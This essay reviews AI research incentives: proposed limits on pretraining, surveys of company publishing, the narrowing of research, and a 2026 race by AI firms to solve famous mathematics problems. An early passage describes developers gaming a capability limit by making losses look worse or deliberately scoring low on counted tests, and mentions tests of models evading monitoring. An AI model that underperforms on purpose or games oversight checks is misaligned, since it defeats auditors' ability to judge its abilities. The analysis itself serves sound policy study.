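The index combines benchmark results, and many benchmarks have answers that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning improves performance on that kind of task, so the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is real on those tests but may overstate the gain in other work. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its writing and its feel for conversation, which the index would hardly measure.

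Kaplan also argued that a company could evade a limit by making its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

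Kaplan's last objection is that if developers may not improve pretraining past a certain point, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task draws effort away from another. Similarly, a limit on one kind of training should push effort toward another. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit intended to make AI safer could thus make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a badly chosen task or a carelessly written marking program does the most damage.

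Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall record among open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if developers could improve their models only through reinforcement learning and put everything into it.

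Larsen and colleagues agree with most of the objections but still support a limit, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could afterwards add rules for later training. Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity misses such advances. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for finished models with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

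Developers now gain from high benchmark scores, but if a capability score were used as a limit, a company close to that limit would gain from a low one. It might hold back on the tests that count toward the limit while doing its best on the tests that customers see. Auditors would then have to look for models that score below their actual ability.

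## Surveys of what AI research studies and what it leaves out

Several research groups, lacking access to companies' internal records, have counted papers, benchmarks and company reports to see which subjects get attention. These counts bear mainly on the second link, the claim that developers move effort toward visible successes. If that claim is right, companies should publish a lot about their models' capabilities and much less about what happens once people depend on them.

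### Papers from five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. The researchers credited each institution with a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, the companies wrote 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. The companies' work received about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the universities' work.

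A keyword search and a language model then picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model sorted them into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment (making a model behave as people intend), risks after deployment, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers), policy, and privacy and security. Company papers clustered in alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. Research on bias came largely from universities.

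Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', which is evidence against the simplest version of the second link. But alignment research also makes a chatbot more helpful and pleasant to use, so some of the companies' safety and reliability papers improved qualities that customers notice immediately.

The survey's best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight subjects and found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. (The rows below add up to slightly more, probably because some papers match two subjects.)

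| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
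| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and coding errors. Accuracy is hard to see, but business customers pay for it. Companies published relatively less than universities on medicine, finance and misinformation. Neither group had any papers on users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it.

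Keyword counts are a crude measure of what research studies. The medical search terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper about misled patients that used none of those words. It would also count a paper on summarising hospital notes that never mentioned a risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The share of research on high-stakes risks could therefore be well above or below the published 4% and 6%.

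Universities do not sell chatbots, so if they publish only 6%, commercial pressure cannot directly explain most of the shortage, though it may do so indirectly. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports that outsiders would need, and have little reason to release data that might hurt sales or help someone sue them. They also blame a school of thought whose followers concentrate on rare catastrophes caused by autonomous models and therefore study the model more than its everyday use. These researchers would have neglected everyday harms even without investors, and counting papers cannot show how much of the shortage is due to each cause.

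### Work that companies keep to themselves

Papers are also a poor measure of effort inside a company. Suppose a developer has 50 people working on reliability and 50 on mathematics. It publishes only five papers on reliability, to keep its methods from rivals, and 50 on mathematics, to attract recruits. A survey of its papers would show ten times as much work on mathematics, although the staff are divided equally. Counting papers can instead overstate safety work if a company publishes its safety research to improve its reputation while most of its staff work on products.

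This problem is probably growing. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position. Their survey also excluded system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, so it missed any test of a model's persuasiveness that a company described only there.

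### What developers report about their own models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source on each subject, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

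Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. The comparison is biased toward outsiders because Reuel and colleagues found the outsiders' work by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects. A paper about privacy was likely to score well on privacy, while a developer's report scored 0 on any subject it left out.

Changes over time are more informative because they show what developers were once willing to publish. Reports on the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs. Three years later, the average for 11 models was 0.18. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. Developers had reported this information before, so difficulty alone cannot explain why they began reporting less. The decline was uneven, though, and the average across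 all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Apparently these companies do not expect buyers to treat silence as a bad sign, although Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts that buyers would.

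Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. One interviewee explained that businesses worry a toxic reply could harm their reputation. Anyone can post a screenshot of an offensive reply, but it takes thousands of replies to show that a model makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another. In this case, companies seem to give more attention to the failure that outsiders can easily see.

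These interviews are some of the most direct evidence for the second link, though they come from a small and unrepresentative group. The scores give it less support. Non-profit developers averaged 0.56 on release reports, the same as companies, and government developers averaged 0.36. One interviewee thought non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources, so companies and non-profits may publish equally little for different reasons.

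### Tests where a low score is good news

Developers usually want high scores, but a high score on a test of weapons knowledge is a reason for concern. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at how three developers reported such tests in spring 2025. They compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist they had all helped to write for disclosing tests of chemical and biological risk.

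Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, and Google's met five of 19. No developer gave a sample question, fully described how its testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusions.

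Small choices in test design made a large difference to what readers could learn. OpenAI tested o3 on multiple-choice questions about faults in virology experiments, each with one right answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so it looked no more capable. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to identify every correct option. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI's report came out, so this is not evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide an improvement.

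Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers of Google's report would have seen steady progress without learning that the model had reached expert level.

Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot, so other developers were probably reporting less. The researchers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

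*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger survey, covering 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of every kind. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

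Ghosh and colleagues also report that the typical benchmark had only three of the 28 recommended documentation items, or 10.7%. Their database had detailed background records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the typical benchmark had no such record. The low figure probably reflects gaps in the database as well as poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators.

The developer was the only source of scores for 0.8% of model and benchmark pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of AI agents and 12.5% on general ones. Outsiders had reported scores for nearly all the safety pairs in the collection, which is reassuring for anyone who distrusts a company's account of its own safety. But the count includes only published scores, so developers might also have skipped these tests or kept their results private.

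### Whether AI research has become narrower

Commercial pressure could also reduce the variety of research, even if each subject still gets some papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on AI papers posted to a large public archive up to August 2020. A program grouped the words in the abstracts into topics. The researchers then calculated several measures of diversity, including

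diversity = Σ *pᵢ* *pⱼ* *dᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of research on topic *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between two topics, which is large when papers rarely combine them. The sum counts each pair of different topics twice, once in each order. If two unrelated topics at distance 1 each take half the research, diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It falls to 0.18 if one topic grows to 90%, and to 0.1 if the two have equal shares but are only 0.2 apart.

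On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Klinger and colleagues also drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, product recommendations and fast chips. Universities did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

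Companies evidently studied what they could sell, which is not necessarily what impresses people. Better predictions of who will click on an advertisement, for example, can earn a great deal of money without attracting public attention. The pattern is stronger evidence that profit steers research than that demonstrations do.

The difference between companies and universities is also less certain than it appears. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each had written. They ran 18 versions of the calculation, and companies' research was clearly narrower in only five. The paper marks all 18 results as at least weakly significant, but most of the printed t-values are too small for that. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. Company money and jobs may have influenced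 those universities, or the best-funded researchers everywhere may have moved to the method that worked.

The data also end more than two years before the launch of ChatGPT, so they cannot show the effects of today's competition for customers and capital. Klinger and colleagues warn that the data may miss undisclosed company research, which they expect to be more applied and therefore even narrower.

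Lotfi and colleagues also cite *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of narrowing, but that study covers scientists in other fields. It analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and excluded computer science and mathematics. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

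Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of research by placing papers in an abstract space, where those on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how far batches of papers spread out. Papers that used AI spread out 4.63% less, and later papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less. Scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data. Funding priorities had almost no relation to where AI spread, which suggests that scientists chose topics where AI worked best.

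*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel papers as well as more citations. This finding is compatible with a narrowing of the literature as a whole. If 20 laboratories each use AI to predict a different protein's structure, every paper may contain something new, but all 20 will still be on closely related topics.

### Ideas that lose on today's tests

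The *Position* paper by Lotfi and colleagues, whose full title begins *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, explains why a loss of variety might matter even while scores keep rising. Its argument has four premises:

1. Ideas that researchers develop for one purpose sometimes prove more important for another.
2. This can happen only if somebody keeps an idea alive while it looks uncompetitive.
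3. A field that judges work mainly by benchmarks gives such ideas less chance of surviving.
4. Safety research may need unexpected ideas more than capability research did, because people have not agreed on what a safe system is.

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait taking on a new function, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the ear. Their best example from AI is backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a neural network. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Researchers popularised it for machine learning only in 1986.

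The history of neural networks illustrates the danger of losing ideas. In the late 1990s a rival method, support vector machines, did better on benchmarks, and most researchers switched to it. The LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, attracted few citations for a decade but was later used in voice assistants that served millions of people. Neural machine translation followed much the same course.

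Both stories support the view that shared tests influence what people work on. They do not show that the delay did harm, since more money might have achieved little before fast chips and large collections of data arrived. Commercial pressure was not the main cause, since many of those who gave up on neural networks worked at universities. Every example also comes from an idea that survived, and Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the ideas that died. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they cannot tell which will matter. The comparison is reasonable, but a funder cannot use it to decide how much to spend on methods that currently perform badly.

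The statistician David Donoho makes the opposing case in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), which Lotfi and colleagues summarise. He argues that shared data, shared code and open competitions let researchers compare and extend one another's work with very little effort, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who can test an idea in a week instead of three months can try 52 ideas a year instead of four. A shared test also gives outsiders a way to prove an unpopular idea, as ImageNet did for neural networks.

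Lotfi and colleagues accept these benefits but cite the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's point that machine learning researchers pursue goals that allow small measurable steps and ignore the rest. The faster progress Donoho describes is therefore real for any problem with a good test, but it may draw researchers away from problems without one. In the same way, the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example respond to exam bonuses by neglecting what the exams don't test.

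The argument about safety depends on how much safety differs from capability. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer, but whether a chatbot should refuse a question about a dangerous medicine depends on standards that people dispute. Mathematicians have also shown that some common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Lotfi and colleagues fear that the field will settle on whichever safety score becomes popular first. They may overstate the contrast, because some safety failures are easy to define. For example, a benchmark can count how often an agent deletes files it was told to keep.

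According to Lotfi and colleagues, Akhtar, Reuel and others (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that saturation, where the best models score close to the maximum, is now the norm. Researchers usually respond by building a harder test and seldom ask whether the old one measured the right thing. Companies also have a reason to want a harder test, because a rise from 98% to 99% makes a poor demonstration. But the new test may have the same faults as the old one. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they measured or didn't define it. Nearly half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it.

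Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but stop them from deciding everything. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for performance and accept the best from each list. It could also choose partly at random among papers of similar quality, as some funders already do with grants. Funders could support unfashionable work for a limited time and later review the results. The field could also treat criticism of its benchmarks as research and reward those who do it well.

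These changes would affect universities and public funders far more than companies, which do not need a conference's approval to launch a model. They could still matter to companies later, because university laboratories could keep developing alternative AI methods, as Intel's laptop team did for processors. The laboratories would need money and computing power for work that does not get the top score on a benchmark. The narrow focus of the richest American universities in Klinger and colleagues' data suggests that money alone would not be enough.

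## The 2026 race to solve famous mathematics problems

In September 2026, OpenAI explained one of its decisions about what to work on, after about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic solved several more such problems before the end of the year. Many leading mathematicians objected, mainly because the companies were treating mathematics as a benchmark.

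### Results from August to December

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per problem. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

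The next result was on a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them in aircraft design and weather forecasting. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included a question about them in its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or the equations can produce a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that they can. In its solution a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

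OpenAI described its method in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try the model on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

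The effort used about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated that this would cost $15–20 million at OpenAI's public prices, including $6–10 million for Navier–Stokes. The remaining tokens went to the Euler result and other problems. OpenAI's account mentions no solution to any other Millennium problem.

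OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took as a sign that the company doubted its result qualified. But OpenAI may simply have had little use for the money, since $1 million would not have covered the computing bill. Doubt about whether the result qualified was still reasonable. The official rules let a solver apply a smooth outside force to the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) called this a "controversial loophole". On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no force.

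OpenAI's model had meanwhile moved on to other problems. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 of them, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

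This release came with much better information about failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 9.3% of them. By OpenAI's own count, the model had fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the whole list. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares this with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. It estimates very roughly that each published result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per published result was nearly 11 times that.

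Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. OpenAI published its prompts, with summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten results.

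One of the October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the points where a function called zeta equals zero have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood cases. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts of the remaining points lay between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with roughly √*x* under the full hypothesis. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. Leech and colleagues think this result took far more computing than the others.

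On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in three fields. One settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a computer must take to solve certain logic puzzles. The third was in quantum field theory.

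Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community certified it the next day. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he had not yet written a paper and that he noted the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. He said he had guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

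GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary sphere only continuously, and proved the main result in Lean.

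### The credit dispute

The rumour that reached OpenAI on 1 September was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, though OpenAI says it realised this only later. The two had been working on Navier–Stokes with several AI tools, including OpenAI's. They used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge made public a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. He also said that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority.

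OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's unpublished work. In September it said that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science, it has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI's Euler result differs from the pair's because it needs no outside force, which is some evidence that the agents did not just copy. A Lean proof cannot settle where the ideas came from, because it shows only that the mathematics is correct.

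Even if no data leaked, the rumour was useful. A company that hears a problem has been solved learns that it is within reach, which is much of what the company needs to know before spending millions of dollars on it. OpenAI might have picked Navier–Stokes anyway. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved, and OpenAI says it focused on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved the Euler problem.

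The race also affected work outside OpenAI. Buckmaster told NPR that the company's haste had forced him to publish preliminary results he was not happy with. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use a developer's tools for unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a chatbot's lemma is useful, but not whether their conversation with it stays confidential.

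### The Fields medallists' argument

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the race. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

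The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that the problems are meant to serve mathematicians' goal of understanding structures. For generations, solving a famous problem was a good test of that understanding because it required a new idea. Other people then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now produce a solution without that discussion and simplification. A company that uses solved problems as a benchmark is therefore pursuing a proxy that no longer guarantees understanding.

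This is an example of Goodhart's law, even without leaked questions or selective reporting. The medallists also argue that pursuing the proxy quickly can damage the goal. Companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work behind them. Mathematicians must then do this work before the ideas are useful. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

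OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper supports the complaint about haste. James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that mathematicians had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said it was "not written for humans" but could advance the field after serious rewriting. But both spoke two weeks after publication, and difficult human proofs have taken much longer to understand.

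An earlier result gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that people can learn from an AI proof, at least when it is short enough to study. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August OpenAI could list five papers by mathematicians and computer scientists that built on the work, one of which disproved another well-known conjecture for real numbers.

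In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) separate two things that mathematicians want from a proof. A logical proof establishes that a statement is true, and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Enormous logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no person could construct one without understanding the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's result an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but not yet a solution. They are equally critical of the opposite failure, in which a persuasive idea without a complete proof blocks other people's work. By their standard, Lean has removed the old problem of incomplete proofs, but AI has made unintelligible proofs a much worse problem.

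Somebody has to turn such answers into explanations. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) takes its title from programmers' term for the future work they create when they write code quickly and leave it untidy. Henry Cohn, a mathematician who has worked on sphere packing, writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating solutions. They often produce "math slop", meaning correct but cryptic arguments full of needless calculation. Human work often goes through the same stage, but mathematicians usually clean it up before they publish.

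The debt could grow quickly. If a specialist needed four weeks to turn one AI result into something others can use, the 372 results of 6 October would take about 31 working years, although a typical one took the model only about three hours of computing. Mathematicians also get less credit for explaining a discovery than for making it, so few have a reason to volunteer. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps fast. The debt may also shrink if AI systems learn to explain their own work. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, someone posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as long as the first. Readers have far less to get through, though the shorter proof may still be hard to understand.

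Tao has also raised the concern that AI will use up the supply of good problems. Mathematicians have to find or invent problems for doctoral students that are hard enough to require a new idea but easy enough to finish in a few years. Cohn describes the published lists of problems as invitations from people who know a subject to people who are entering it. Those who accept are expected to explain their solutions and, when they can, propose new problems. A company that works through 4,000 problems and publishes answers without explanations uses up problems without replacing them.

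### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers is closer to the second group, and he worried that the letter treated this temperament as a mistake. He discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and early access to some of its models, but has never taken payment from the company.

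This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't make AI less threatening. Mathematicians who love solving problems lose more when a machine solves them first than those who mainly want to know why the answer is true.

Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, beginning with the case of cubes. He did not know that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, and he discovered a useful fact about sequences along the way. A solved problem can therefore still teach a student who has not looked up the answer, but it is harder to turn into a publishable thesis. If open problems are depleted, as Tao fears, careers may suffer more than education.

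In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic algebra to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not studied. He also compares mathematics with finding longitude at sea, which was once a celebrated problem and is now done by satellite receivers.

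The longitude comparison works only if people want only the answer, which the medallists deny. The comparison with finite simple groups is better, but mathematicians wrote each part of that proof and could answer questions about it. Perhaps nobody will understand any part of a long AI proof at first. Nguyen works for a company that competes in this race, though his argument does not depend on that.

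In the same collection, the postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan applies the criticism to the profession itself. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities hire by publication lists and count papers and citations. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also finds it naive to complain that companies have commercial goals, since nobody had reason to expect anything else.

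Doğan is right that the companies did not invent this proxy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, universities were already offering a bonus for the measurable task. This worked tolerably well while researchers had to understand a subject to publish in it, but AI has removed that safeguard. If universities gave more credit for explanations, they would reduce Cohn's debt whatever the companies did. They would have less influence on a company that solves problems to impress investors, unless newspaper reporters also began to ask whether anyone understood the solution.

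### Why the companies chose mathematics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported advances in mathematics by early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Publicity is an obvious motive, though it explains the announcements better than it explains the research. OpenAI has been fairly open about this motive, saying that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report the progress of its models. Gizmodo noticed that OpenAI had first revealed its next major model, Astra, in the third paragraph of the August post about ten mathematical results. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes companies racing to solve the highest-profile problems to demonstrate what their models can do.

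The way OpenAI began the September search is better evidence. It started on the day it heard that others had succeeded, while its model was still in training, and it chose the Millennium problems and a few other high-impact ones. If it had only wanted to measure the model's reasoning, it could have listed famous and obscure problems in advance and reported how many the model solved. The October release, with its list of about 4,000 problems, was much closer to such a test.

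Easy checking is also a strong reason for AI companies to work on mathematics. Google DeepMind cited this reason in July 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It noted that a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, and said that advanced mathematical reasoning could open new frontiers in science and technology. Automatic checking lets thousands of agents work with little supervision and makes the tasks useful for reinforcement learning. But it cannot explain why companies worked on the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can check a proof of an obscure theorem just as easily.

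OpenAI says it values mathematics partly for its uses in other sciences. After the unit-distance result in May, the company suggested that better mathematical reasoning could help research in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* calls faster discovery one of the most effective ways to pursue the company's mission. The famous results have had little immediate use. Proving that a specially forced fluid can break down will not improve weather forecasts, and Leech and colleagues rated the practical value of the October zeta result as "none". Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes would give scientists new tools for studying turbulence and lift. If so, the scientific value lies largely in the explanation of the proof, and OpenAI released its September proof before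 anyone had written a good explanation of it.

Mathematics is also a demanding test of reasoning. OpenAI told mathematicians in October that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences so that it could develop tools for those fields faster. Unsolved problems also avoid contamination of the test by answers in the training data. Yet Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, argued in October that outsiders cannot tell how far the models' ability extends beyond fields where answers can be checked. The objection is sound because outsiders could not use the model that produced the October results. Released models performed disappointingly when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work, which suggests that the ability does not carry over completely.

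In a research roundup early in 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that evaluation would have to move from solving problems toward working out which ones to solve. For example, proving the Riemann hypothesis on request would not show that an AI system could have come up with the hypothesis itself.

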